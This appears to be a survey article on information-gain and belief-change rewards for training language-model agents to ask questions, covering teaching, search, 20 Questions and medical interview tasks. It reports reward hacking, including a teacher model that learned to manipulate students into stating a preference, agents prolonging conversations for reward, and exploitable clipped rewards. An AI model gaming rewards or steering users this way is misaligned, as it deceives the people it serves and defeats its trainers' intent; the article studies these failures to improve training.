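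| Size of the change in belief, in any direction | 74% | 66.5% | 81.5% | 33% |
| Certainty (low entropy), right or wrong | 48.25% | 0.5% | 96% | 64.75% |

The belief-change rewards in the first two rows both helped the teacher adapt, mainly to students who preferred stories. The logarithmic version did so without making the teaching worse, according to the judge.

Rewarding the probability itself instead of its rise led the teacher to prolong conversations. If the student reveals the preference in the first turn and the probability stays at 0.9 for ten turns, this version gives a reward of 0.4 ten times, while rewarding the rise gives 0.4 once. The teacher could therefore get more reward by continuing to talk after it had nothing left to learn.

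The certainty reward had a worse effect, because the teacher learned to steer all students toward hands-on activities. It almost always lost the comparison with story students and almost always won with hands-on students, so the effect doesn't show in its average of 48%. In one conversation, a student says that they love stories and games, and the teacher replies, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too." The student soon claims to learn best by doing things. The reward depends only on how sure the classifier is, so persuading the student worked as well as discovering their real preference.

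The expected information gain calculation in the animal game assumes that the guesser's questions don't change the hidden animal. A user simulator that changes its stated preference breaks this assumption. Including the true preference in the reward fixes the problem during training, because steering a student who prefers stories toward experiments then lowers the score.

This is a very easy test of curiosity, since there is only one bit to discover and a direct question reveals it. After about 10,000 training steps, the teacher rewarded for the rise in probability had learned to ask in its first turn. Wan and colleagues also built a harder task, in which an adviser must choose among eight exercise plans using five relevant facts about a person, mixed in with fifteen irrelevant ones. But they report results on that task only for an agent that followed a hand-written script, which succeeded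 88% of the time.

### Questions that uncover hidden instructions

People who ask for help with a document rarely mention everything they want from it. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this problem into a training task, using an existing collection of 519 writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields, such as law, medicine and civil engineering. Each writing task has an objective, some input facts, a recommended procedure and a specification of the finished document. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, received only the objective and the facts. It could ask a user simulator up to five questions, and then GPT-4o wrote the document using the conversation.

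The team rewarded each question separately because scoring the finished document would have given a weak training signal. Useful questions were rare early on, and the quality of a long document depends on many things besides the questions. The team split the hidden procedure and specification into numbered sentences and had the simulator list the ones it would use to answer each question.

reward = 1 if the answer uses at least one hidden sentence, and 0 otherwise

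This reward requires no probabilities, candidate answers or estimate of anyone's beliefs, which makes it practical for open-ended work where calculating EIG would be very hard. But it is crude, because a question that uncovers one trivial sentence gets the same reward as one that uncovers ten vital sentences. Although Huang and colleagues describe their aim as rewarding new information, the formula doesn't account for whether an earlier answer already contained the sentence, so asking the same successful question five times would earn five points.

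A separate language model graded each document against a checklist drawn from the hidden specification. Documents based on the trained model's questions met 65% of the checklist, compared with 50% for the untrained Qwen model's questions and 51% for GPT-4o's. Training Qwen to imitate synthetic conversations lowered its score to 46%. Mazzaccara and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained their question asker only on good examples, so imitation may generally be a poor way to teach this skill. The trained model's questions raised the score from 46% with no questions to 83% in social science, but only from 41% to 53% in technology.

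The checklist comes from the same hidden text that the reward encourages the agent to uncover. That is reasonable if the hidden text represents what the user wants, but it favors the trained model. In a more independent test, three annotators compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained model and OpenAI's o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%, and the rest were ties. For outlines of the finished documents, the figures were 50% and 22%. The "42%" and "28%" in the paper's abstract are the differences between these wins and losses, not win rates.

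The annotators judged how well the questions would inspire a brainstorming session, not how much they would reveal. The trained model's questions do read like brainstorming prompts. For a plan to teach mathematics to young children, it asked how to create a flexible framework that adapts to students' engagement and understanding. Broad questions like this can relate to many hidden sentences at once, and the reward doesn't penalize vagueness.

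### Looking for events that the current rules predict badly

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve a language model's predictions of what each action will do in a small text game, without changing the model's weights. The unknown is how the game's world works. Water turns a seed into a plant, one grown plant feeds a small baby animal, and two grown plants feed a large one. The game gives no reward and sets no task.

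The system repeats three steps. An explorer plays the game and collects events. A language model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, reads some of these events and proposes rules in plain English. Another copy of Phi-3-mini then receives the rules in its prompt and calculates how probable they make the events. The system always keeps the new rules if the events become more probable, and occasionally keeps them even if they don't, which helps it avoid getting stuck. The explorer, which is the curious part of the system, is a very small neural network rather than a language model, and it receives the game as symbols.

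The team tried two main rewards for the explorer. One is prediction error:

−log P(outcome | situation, action, current rules)

The other is Schmidhuber's learning progress:

|log P(outcome | old rules) − log P(outcome | new rules)|

with the situation and action again given. The absolute value means that the explorer also earns a reward when the new rules make predictions worse, since this marks something the model has forgotten. A third version averaged learning progress over six types of event, which the team defined by hand, and smoothed it over time.

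In the table, 1 is a perfect score over the whole training run, and 0 means the rules were no better than having no rules. Each score is an average over eight runs.

| Explorer | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress, event by event | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
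| Learning progress, by type of event | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Hand-written, matches the test events | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Prediction error clearly did best among the learned explorers. Learning progress on single events did worse than acting at random, because the explorer mostly walked from object to object and the rules explained little besides that movement. Averaging learning progress by type helped, but its lead over random play was small compared with the variation between runs.

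The noisy TV problem would suggest the opposite, but this game suits prediction error unusually well. Its outcomes contain no randomness, so the explorer can't get stuck on noise. Complicated events also take more words to describe, which makes them harder for a language model to predict, so prediction error led the explorer toward the most instructive events almost automatically. Levy and colleagues point this out and don't expect it to hold in more complex environments.

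Learning progress was also at a disadvantage in this system because its reward is exactly zero for every event when a round ends with the same rules it started with, since the old and new predictions are identical. The system accepted about 20% of proposed rules early on, but this fell to about 2%. At five proposals per round, the lower rate would leave the rules unchanged in about nine rounds out of ten. This probably explains part of the poor result, and why smoothing over time helped. The problem comes from measuring progress when a model learns in rare jumps, so it is only a weak argument against learning progress in general.

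The rules were weaker than the scores suggest. With the prediction-error explorer, the correct outcome was among the model's top three guesses in 74% of tests for growing plants, but only 29% for large animals and 2% for small ones. When the team reworded the game's descriptions without changing how the game worked, all three figures fell to zero. Many of the rules contained copied examples of events, which did not match the new wording.

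### If the task's reward disappeared

Most of these teams didn't test an agent that keeps training on its curiosity reward after the task reward is removed, so the following discussion of that case is inferred from the formulas.

If the task reward were zero, CDE would give no bonus, because it caps the bonus at a fraction of that reward. The critic's version would also give none, because its cap depends on an estimate that would shrink to zero. CD-RLHF would still give a bonus, and the model would produce odd text until the prediction network learned to predict it, limited only by the penalty for straying from the original model. Nothing would specifically reward the model for asking questions.

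With a belief-change reward, the teacher would ask about the student's preference and then gain little further reward, since the classifier's confidence could not rise much more. It would have no reason to use the answer in its lesson. With a reward for the probability itself, it would prolong the conversation as long as it could. With the certainty reward, it would push students toward whatever preference was easiest to get them to state.

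Huang and colleagues had already left the task out of the reward, which never depended on the finished document. The reward also did not penalize questions, so the agent would probably use all five turns even when the first answer was enough, and it would not learn from the reward to stop asking and start writing.

WorldLLM's explorer also trained without a task, and with the prediction-error reward it learned to grow every kind of plant and animal in the game. This reward should keep it seeking out whatever the rules fail to predict, including pure noise if the game had any. An explorer rewarded for learning progress should ignore noise, but it would also stop being rewarded for exploring whenever the rules stopped changing, even if much of the world was still unexplained.

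## Rewarding each turn for moving toward the right answer, October 2025 to February 2026

Wan and colleagues used a separate classifier to track what their teaching agent had found out about a student. From October 2025, other teams used the agent itself to estimate what it had found out. Three of their methods, IGPO, InfoReasoner and ΔBelief-RL, combine a reward for changes in the agent's beliefs with an outcome reward, and all three beat training on outcomes alone. The methods differ in how they measure belief and spread credit over the turns, and these differences affect which behaviour the reward encourages.

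### The probability of the known answer after each search

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, introduced IGPO to train agents that answer factual questions by searching the web. In each turn the agent writes some reasoning and a query, and Google returns snippets of web pages. The agent can take up to ten turns and answers in the last one.

With only an outcome reward, GRPO gets no training signal from a question when all the attempts at it (16 in this case) score the same. Wang and colleagues call this "advantage collapse" and found it in a large share of training groups, especially with smaller models.

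IGPO gets a signal from these groups too. After each search, the training code adds the known answer to the conversation and reads the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens. For an answer of L tokens, the belief is

b = exp((1/L) Σ log(probability of each token))

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a belief of 0.6. Taking the mean keeps a long answer from scoring close to zero just because it is long. The reward for the search is then

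r(t) = b(t) − b(t−1)

The last turn gets an outcome reward instead. This reward is an F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the known answer, or a penalty if the output has the wrong format.

IGPO normalises all the rewards from the 16 attempts together, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then credits each turn with its own normalised reward plus those of all later turns in the same attempt. A search that only helps two turns later can therefore earn credit, but so can a useless search that happens to come before a good one.

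Subtracting the average also changes the incentive to search. A search that changes nothing scores zero, so after the subtraction it adds minus the average to the totals of the turns before it. This lowers those totals if the average is positive and raises them if it is negative, which can happen when most searches made the right answer look less likely. This follows from the formulas, and the paper doesn't test whether it affects behaviour.

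The tests used seven question sets. Most questions in three of the sets need a single fact, while those in the other four require the agent to combine several. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100 for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The averages for each kind of question are calculated from the paper's results.

| Model and reward | Single-fact questions | Several-fact questions | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
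| 3B, outcome only | 40.5 | 26.2 | 32.3 |
| 3B, belief change only | 38.0 | 31.7 | 34.4 |
| 3B, both (IGPO) | 52.4 | 44.0 | 47.6 |
| 7B, outcome only | 55.6 | 49.2 | 51.9 |
| 7B, belief change only | 53.2 | 52.6 | 52.8 |
| 7B, both (IGPO) | 59.8 | 57.9 | 58.7 |

The combination gained 15.3 points over the outcome reward at 3 billion parameters and 6.8 points at 7 billion. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to advantage collapse, which affects weaker models more because they more often fail all 16 attempts. The 6.8-point gain may be slightly overstated. DeepResearcher, an earlier 7-billion-parameter agent trained only on outcomes, had a published score of 53.9, and the gain over that score would be 4.8 points.

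At both model sizes, the belief-change reward alone did better than the outcome reward on questions that need several facts, and slightly worse on single-fact questions. This fits with credit assignment being its main benefit, since there is little credit to divide when a question takes one search.

Wang and colleagues also take the runs without an outcome reward as evidence that the agent can't hack the belief-change reward, meaning raise it without doing what the trainer wants. The runs show that optimising this reward didn't ruin the agent's answers, but not that every rise in belief came from evidence. Each turn also contains the agent's own reasoning, which can change its belief without help from the search results.

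The formula could reward overconfidence. Suppose the evidence makes one answer 60% likely and another 40%. An agent whose beliefs match the evidence gives the true answer a probability of 0.52 on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If its reasoning makes it certain of the likelier answer, the average rises to 0.60, so the agent gains 0.08 without having learned anything new. A logarithmic reward prevents this because its penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the true answer approaches zero.

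Later descriptions of IGPO use logarithms. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), which compares ways to train search agents, defines IGPO's reward as a difference of log probabilities and normalises the turn rewards separately from the outcome reward. The weakness above and the exact side effect on the number of searches are therefore specific to the first version.

*IG-Search* (2026) checks for reward hacking more directly, using a similar reward for each search and a 3-billion-parameter model. On average, the first search gained the most information and the third the least, and this order held throughout training. The paper argues that an agent hacking the reward would have inflated all three gains until they converged. The stable order rules out that kind of hacking, but an agent could still inflate its gains while keeping them in the same order.

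### Grouping answers by meaning

IGPO measures a model's belief in one exact wording of the answer. If the reference answer is "Bolton, England", a model that is sure of the place but would write just "Bolton" can look less certain than it is. InfoReasoner, the method Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) present in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, measures belief in a meaning rather than an exact wording.

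For each search, InfoReasoner samples twelve answers from the model with the search results in its prompt and twelve without them. A separate language model groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" do when the question asks for a name. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its sampled answers, and the entropy over the groups measures how unsure the model is about the answer, not its wording.

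The paper's theory treats the fall in this entropy as the value of a search. Hu and colleagues didn't train on it, however, because search results that make the model confidently wrong also lower the entropy. Wan and colleagues' certainty reward had the same flaw. InfoReasoner's actual training reward uses the known answer:

r = log P(right group | question and search results) − log P(right group | question alone)

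An attempt gets 1 point if its final answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Its score is these points plus λ times the average r over its searches, where λ is a weight.

The paper proves that the entropy gains over an episode add up to the total fall in uncertainty, because each turn starts from the belief the previous turn ended with. The training reward loses this property because it compares every search with having no evidence, so two searches that find the same decisive page would both earn the full reward. Averaging over the searches keeps the agent from gaining reward by repeating a search, but doesn't penalize the repetition. Sampling also causes a problem that IGPO avoids. If none of the twelve sampled answers is right, the group of right answers has zero probability and its logarithm is undefined, so training needs a substitute value.

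One of the paper's examples shows why it is hard to credit each search fairly. The question is in which city the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed. One document names the band, Buzzcocks, and another gives its home town, Bolton. The second document raised the model's belief in Bolton more than the first did, and together they raised it by more than the sum of their separate gains. If an agent reads them in that order, a strictly turn-by-turn reward gives the extra gain to the second search, although the agent needed the band's name from the first search to know what to look for. IGPO's running total gives the first search a share of that gain.

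Hu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and tested them on seven question sets that IGPO's team also used. The scores aren't comparable with IGPO's, because InfoReasoner's tests count only exact matches. With 3 billion parameters, InfoReasoner got 34.6% of answers right, compared with 29.9% when trained the same way with only the outcome reward (λ = 0). With 7 billion parameters, it got 39.1%, compared with 33.7% for the best version of Search-R1, an agent trained on outcomes alone.

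The gain from 29.9% to 34.6% probably overstates the reward's effect, because 34.6% is the best of five scores on the same benchmarks that the paper reports. As λ rose from 0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.2, the scores were 32.7%, 31.5%, 34.6%, 30.4% and 32.0%. All five are above 29.9%, so the reward probably does help, but they vary with no clear pattern, which suggests that chance moves the result by a point or two. The five scores average 32.2%, a gain of 2.3 points.

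The 3-billion-parameter agent also solved 30.0% of the problems in WebDetective, a benchmark of long searches, compared with 26.5% for Search-R1. Better searching explains little of this improvement, because the benchmark's score for searching rose only from 0.905 to 0.910. Better use of evidence may explain more, since the score for using evidence rose from 0.250 to 0.269. On mathematics problems with a Python tool, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 85.8%, compared with 80.2% and 84.6% for two other agents of the same size. The agents differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

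Information gain can also guide the collection of training data. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to choose which unfinished attempts to extend, so that more of the searches during training go to promising attempts.

### How ΔBelief-RL scores a question

Auzina and colleagues applied the same idea to the game 20 Questions. The secret is a common English noun, and unlike Mazzaccara and colleagues' questioner, the agent doesn't see a list of candidates. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model simulated the user. The smaller agent won no games at first, so both agents first learned to imitate questions from games that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had won.

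To measure the agent's belief, the training code appends "Is the secret" and the true word to the conversation so far, then reads the probability the agent gives to that word. The method uses the logarithmic belief-change reward, and ΔBelief is the change in the log of this probability over a turn. Reading the probability takes little compute compared with playing the game.

The team checked this measure in two ways before training on it. First, they had the Qwen3 models read games played by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. Belief in the secret rose as the questions went on, and it rose faster in the games that DeepSeek won. Second, they had an agent propose eight questions each turn, got the simulator's answer to each, and continued with whichever question raised belief the most. This clearly increased the share of games won for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

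The best-of-eight test shows that the measure tracks progress, but it is weaker evidence that the questions are good. The selection depends on the secret, so it can favour lucky guesses as much as good strategy. If the secret is an otter and one of the eight questions happens to mention river animals, the test will tend to choose that question even when a broader one would be better for a player who doesn't know the secret.

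In training, the reward for each turn has three parts:

reward = result of the game + λ × max(ΔBelief, 0) + penalties

Every turn in a won game receives 2 points. The max sets any fall in belief to zero, so the agent is rewarded when belief in the secret rises but is not penalized for a fall. Each turn carries a penalty of 0.05 to encourage short games. The penalty is 1 for repeating a question and 5 for asking an invalid one.

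ΔBelief-RL then compares rewards turn by turn, whereas ordinary GRPO compares whole attempts. The agent plays 16 games with the same secret, and the algorithm compares the reward for, say, the fifth question in each game with the group's average for that question. Every token in the question gets the resulting credit. A question gets credit only for its own belief gain and the result of the game, whereas a turn in IGPO also gets credit for later belief gains.

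This makes the credit more specific, but the comparison isn't always fair. All 16 games start from the same point, but by the tenth question they have diverged. An agent that has nearly found the secret has little belief left to gain, so its tenth question may earn less than that of an agent only starting to make progress.

### What the reward taught on 20 Questions

The main comparison was with StarPO, an earlier method that applies GRPO to whole multi-turn episodes. Agents trained with StarPO received the same reward for winning and the same penalties, but no belief-change reward. The test used more than 400 words absent from training, with eight games per word.

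| Agent | Games won after imitation only | StarPO | ΔBelief-RL | Words found at least once in eight games, StarPO | Same, ΔBelief-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% | 45.7% | 53.1% |
| 4B | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% | 59.1% | 64.0% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 35.65% for the larger ΔBelief-RL agent.) The gains of 8 and 9 points over StarPO are large compared with the variation of about 1 point between runs of the test. The team also tuned the StarPO baseline's learning rate for each model. ΔBelief-RL differs from StarPO both in its belief-change reward and in comparing individual turns, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

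Both agents beat DeepSeek-V3.2, which won 14.4% of games, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which won 8.8%. This is weaker evidence for small models than it seems, because only the small ones had practised under the game's rules. The user simulator ends the game whenever a question mentions the secret, so an agent can ask about a category and name several of its members in one question, such as whether the secret is a vegetable like a carrot, an onion or a potato. Auzina and colleagues say their agent learned to do this, and call it the optimal policy for this environment.

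In the opening example about animals, such a question would have three possible replies (yes, no and finished), so it could gain up to 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for a plain yes-or-no question. The agent learned to get more information per turn, but part of that skill works only with a lenient referee. StarPO's agent trained with the same referee and could have learned the same trick, so the gap between the two agents may partly reflect how quickly each learned it.

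In one of the team's sample games, the agent also still kept track of the answers poorly. The secret was "honeycrisp", and the 4-billion-parameter agent learned from its tenth question that the fruit was an apple, a pear or an orange. It then asked about bananas, grapes, peaches, pineapples and cherries, which that answer had already ruled out, before winning on its nineteenth question. Mazzaccara and colleagues' agent had the same problem.

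On average, though, ΔBelief-RL cut repeated questions and shortened games faster than StarPO did. The agent did about as well with user simulators it hadn't trained with. The larger version won 31.2% of games when the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered and 37.6% when DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

If the reward works by teaching more informative questions, the agent's belief in the secret should rise faster after training. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it did after ΔBelief-RL, while StarPO's agent stayed close to the model that had only imitated games. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the belief curves were about the same for all three, even though ΔBelief-RL had more than doubled the share of games won. The smaller model's improvement must therefore have come at least partly from something this measure of belief doesn't capture, such as fewer repeated questions or better final guesses.

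### The size of the reward, and the effect of clipping

Setting λ, the weight of the belief-change reward, to 0.1 gave the best results on the validation words. A weight of 0.05 also worked, but training collapsed at 0.5 or above.

The scale of the measurements helps explain this. A single turn could change the log belief by about −22 to 24. If the secret is equally likely to be any of 10,000 nouns, finding it raises the log belief by only 9.2 over the whole game. A jump of 24 in one turn means the model multiplied its belief by about 26 billion, so its earlier belief must have been far too low. As the first section explained, the logarithm doesn't correct unreasonable starting beliefs like this. With λ at 0.1, a jump of 24 earns 2.4 points, slightly more than winning the game. With λ at 0.5, it earns 12, so the result of the game hardly affects the total reward.

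The team clipped falls in belief because they are as extreme as rises. Without clipping, large negative rewards outweighed the reward for winning and made training unstable. Compressing all the values into a narrow range also worked less well than clipping, because it removed useful differences between questions. Of the penalties and other additions the team used to stabilise training, the small penalty for each turn had the largest effect.

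Clipping lets the agent gain extra reward by losing belief and regaining it, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. Without clipping, the rewards over a game add up to the final log belief minus the initial one, so losing and regaining belief adds nothing. The following calculation shows the problem by applying the paper's formula, without λ, to made-up beliefs.

| Belief in the secret | Log change | Clipped reward |
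|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.04 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.04 → 0.02 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Total | 1.39 | 2.08 |

The agent ends with the same belief it had after the first turn, yet it has earned 50% more. Auzina and colleagues don't report any agent that learned to exploit this, and their credit assignment makes it less likely. The question that lowered the belief gets no belief-change reward, which usually puts it below the group's average for that turn. It also gets no credit for the later recovery. Training should therefore make that question less probable, unless the game was won. IGPO's running totals would remove this protection, because they would give that question credit for the recovery.

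Comparing turn by turn does not prevent a related problem within a single turn. In the first section's example, a model wrongly treats an unrelated coin toss as evidence and raises the probability of four of eight equally likely animals to 20% each. The unclipped reward for this mistake is negative on average. Half the time, the true animal is among those four, and its probability rises from 12.5% to 20%, a gain of 0.68 bits. Clipping keeps this gain and sets the losses to zero, so the average reward becomes +0.34 bits. The agent is then rewarded for asking a question that reveals nothing, because its beliefs change when it hears the answer.

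This is close to the noisy TV problem. It would matter most for a model that overreacts to weak evidence, and changes of 24 in the log belief suggest that these models sometimes do. The reward for winning and the penalties both counteract it, so it may have little effect when λ is small. Still, it makes the clipped reward a biased measure of information gained, even when averaged over many games.

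Potential-based shaping keeps the cancellation instead. *TIPS* (Xie et al., 2026) used this principle to reward each turn of a search agent, and a 7-billion-parameter model's average exact-match score was 11.8% higher, in relative terms, than with PPO. This result doesn't show whether clipping was worthwhile in 20 Questions, where the unclipped version trained badly.

### Longer games and new kinds of dialogue

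Training games ended after 20 questions. When the agents were allowed 50 at test time, they kept finding more of the secrets, and the larger agent's lead over StarPO grew from 9 percentage points to 26. An agent that had learned a fixed routine for 20 turns wouldn't improve like this. ΔBelief-RL reduced repetition, which may partly explain the improvement, since an agent that often repeats itself gets little from extra questions.

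The team then tested the agents on four tasks without further training. Three of the tasks came from PAPRIKA, but ΔBelief-RL trained its agents only on the game 20 Questions, so they had less variety to generalise from than PAPRIKA's. The table shows how much higher the ΔBelief-RL agents' single-attempt success rate was than that of StarPO's agents, in percentage points.

| Task | Test set | User simulator | Lead at 1.7B | Lead at 4B |
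|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess my city | 185 cities | Qwen3, 14B | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Murder mystery | 50 cases | Qwen3, 235B | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Customer service | 200 problems | Qwen3, 235B | 5.1 | 11.1 |

In the fourth task, personalisation, the agent had three turns to learn about a person before answering their request, such as a request for help with a budget. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the person and graded the answers from 1 to 10. Across 1,000 requests, agents trained with ΔBelief-RL scored up to 15% higher than those trained with existing methods.

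Guess my city is the closest of these to the training game because the agent still has to identify one hidden thing in 20 turns, although it can ask open questions. Success there is therefore the weakest evidence of transfer. In the sample games, ΔBelief-RL's agent found the Indian city of Ujjain in nine questions by asking about its religious importance, while StarPO's agent went through India's states one at a time and needed sixteen. The team also added checks that stop an agent from naming several cities at once, which makes this result more trustworthy than the one on 20 Questions.

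The murder mystery produced the largest gains, but it is the least reliable test. It has only 50 cases, each with at most five suspects, and nothing checks whether the agent combines several questions or accusations. The simulator's standard for solving a case also seems loose. In one sample game, the agent trained only to imitate games won by writing a series of nearly identical sentences, cut off mid-word, in which it called the housekeeper the most likely murderer, among other things.

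Customer service is a better test, because the agent has to work out the cause of a problem from what a customer can observe. When a car shook while standing still, ΔBelief-RL's agent asked about the engine, the oil and the ignition before suggesting a worn engine mount. StarPO's agent used almost all its questions to ask about the car's make and failed. The simulator contributed to this failure by repeatedly changing its answer between Honda and Toyota. It is hard to tell how many failures on this task came from similar contradictions.

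The results are decent evidence that training on one guessing game improves how small models ask questions in other conversations. None of the four tasks tests open-ended tool use, though. In each, another model has the missing information and reveals some of it when asked, and asking is the agent's assigned job. An agent working in a computer's files has to discover that there is something to find, choose where to look and recognise what matters. IGPO and InfoReasoner do use tools, but mostly a search engine to answer questions with short, known answers.

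All three methods also need the right answer during training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits IGPO in open-ended work. Auzina and colleagues add that when a task has several good solutions, rewarding belief in only one could make the agent's answers less varied. For example, a coding agent that found a different but equally good fix for a bug could lose belief in the reference fix and so get no reward for finding it.

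## Why agents trained only on results can stop asking useful questions, March 2026

IGPO, InfoReasoner and ΔBelief-RL all did better than training on outcomes alone. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for what goes wrong when the outcome is the only reward. An agent needs to choose questions that bring in useful information and update its beliefs when the answers arrive. If it does both badly, they argue, an outcome reward gives it little help in improving either. They call this failure information self-locking.

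### How each weakness hides the other

Suppose an agent has one question left before it must guess, and four animals are still possible. A question that splits them two against two raises its chance of guessing correctly from 1/4 to 1/2, provided it uses the answer. Let a be the probability that the agent asks this question instead of a useless one, and b the probability that it uses the answer. Its chance of winning is then

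1/4 + (1/4 × a × b)

If the agent always uses the answer, asking the good question 20% of the time instead of 10% adds 2.5 percentage points to its win rate. If it uses only one in ten answers, the same improvement adds only 0.25 points. An effect ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as many games to distinguish from luck, so training gives the good question very little credit. Likewise, an agent that rarely asks good questions gains little from learning to use the answers.

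Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *ECHO*, prove a related limit on credit assignment. If good and bad questions can lead to the same total score for an episode, no formula that uses only the total can always give each question the right credit. This limit applies to single episodes. In plain policy-gradient training, the errors cancel over enough episodes, so the practical problem is how many that takes.

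The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had to find a secret number by asking about its properties. The model learned faster when it received credit for each turn than when it received one score for the whole episode, and it asked fewer questions that didn't rule out any numbers. A program worked out which numbers were still possible after each answer, so a good question earned credit even if the model then ignored the answer.

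### Guessing preferences and interviewing patients

Zou and colleagues studied self-locking in two tasks. In the first, preference estimation, the agent must work out how much a user cares about each of several film attributes. It can see every film's score on every attribute. In the "gated" version, it picks two films and two or three attributes, and a program playing the user reports which film the user prefers on those attributes alone. The agent then revises its estimate of each preference, a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5. It earns a reward only if its final estimate is closer to the truth than the starting estimate by a set margin. In the "full" version, every comparison covers all six or eight attributes, and the reward grows with the improvement in the estimate.

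A question in the gated version counts as informative if each film beats the other on at least one of the chosen attributes. If one film is better on all of them, the user will never prefer the other, so the question has an expected information gain of zero. This test is rough, because earlier answers may already have settled a comparison that involves a trade-off. Belief updating is measured by the rise in similarity between the agent's estimate and the user's true preferences.

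The second task adapts a simulated medical interview from *MediQ* (2024), in which a language model plays a patient and the agent starts with only part of the case. Llama-3 and GPT-4 struggled to gather the information they needed. As *ALFA* (2025) describes the original set-up, the agent decides after each answer whether to ask more or give its conclusion. *ALFA* used this set-up to compare question askers, with the same model always deciding when to stop and what to conclude. This is one way to measure the quality of the questions separately from how well the answers are used.

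In Zou and colleagues' version, the agent reads a short description of the patient and a medical question with four possible answers. It alternates between asking the patient one question and rating its support for each answer from 0 to 1. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model plays the patient, and the agent earns a reward if its final choice is right. Zou and colleagues measure each question by the number of new clinical facts in the reply, so a trivial fact counts as much as a decisive symptom. They measure each update to the ratings by how much it widens the gap between the right answer's rating and the highest rating given to a wrong answer.

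### Higher scores without better questions

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each task, using PPO and only an outcome reward. In both tasks, the reward rose during training and belief updating improved a little, while the informativeness of the questions stayed flat or fell.

The team kept the questions and answers fixed and changed only what updated the beliefs. More informative questions were clearly associated with higher rewards when a hand-written rule or a much stronger language model did the updating, but only weakly when the agent did it. This is good evidence that poor updating hides the value of good questions, which is one half of self-locking.

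The evidence for the other half comes from a test in MediQ in which every reply from the patient became "Unknown".

| Agent | Score with real answers | Score with only "Unknown" | Drop | Belief consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 | 78.7 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 | 92.8 |

An agent that depends on the patient's answers should do much worse without them. After training, removing the answers lowered the agent's score by about half as much as before, and the rise in belief consistency means the agent kept more closely to its first judgement. Zou and colleagues conclude that the answers affected the agent's decisions less after training. Training raised the score by 19.75 points with real answers and by 25 points with none, so all of the improvement could have come from the agent getting better at answering from the opening description.

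That isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent whose first judgement is more often right should change its mind less, just as a doctor who recognises a disease straight away has less to learn from further questions. The test shows that the agent relied less on answers, but not that it became worse at using them when it needed them.

The test may have had 400 cases, since all four scores are multiples of 0.25, and with that many cases the difference between the two drops could plausibly be due to chance. The 61.00 probably comes from a different run or setting than the paper's main results, where the same model scores 39.00 before training and only 50.50 after PPO with the outcome reward.

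### The theorem and its assumptions

Zou and colleagues also prove a theorem about how slowly an agent improves when it starts out bad at both abilities. They define two quantities:

- I, the informativeness of the agent's questions, is how much the answers would raise a perfect Bayesian's belief in the truth over an episode, on average.
- C, the agent's ability to update, is the average total of all the rises in its own belief in the truth. It ignores the falls, as ΔBelief-RL's clipped reward does.

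The self-locking region is where both quantities are below small thresholds. Inside it, a training step of size η can improve them by at most

increase in I ≤ η × α × C

increase in C ≤ η × (β₁ × I + β₂ × C)

plus terms that become negligible when η is small. The constants α, β₁ and β₂ depend on the problem. The first line says that questions can improve only slowly while updating is poor. The second has an extra term because an agent can get somewhat better at using the same evidence without asking anything new.

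The proof assumes that the expected reward depends only on the agent's final belief in the truth, and that a small difference in belief now makes at most a proportionally small difference later. It also assumes that harmful changes in belief are equally large on average whatever the agent asks. This is doubtful, because a confusing question probably misleads a language model more than a simple one does. The proof further assumes that one answer can raise the agent's belief by at most a fixed multiple of C, and that the information the agent's questions could still supply is at most a fixed multiple of I. It also requires technical conditions, such as bounded gradients and a user who always gives the same answer to the same question.

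The argument depends largely on the limit on what one answer can do. If an agent with a low C can't gain much from any answer, it follows almost immediately that choosing a better question won't gain it much either. The theorem is best understood as a precise statement of the mechanism, and the evidence that real agents behave this way has to come from the experiments.

The theorem also gives a minimum time in the region, which is roughly

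(1 / ηm) × log(ε / I₀)

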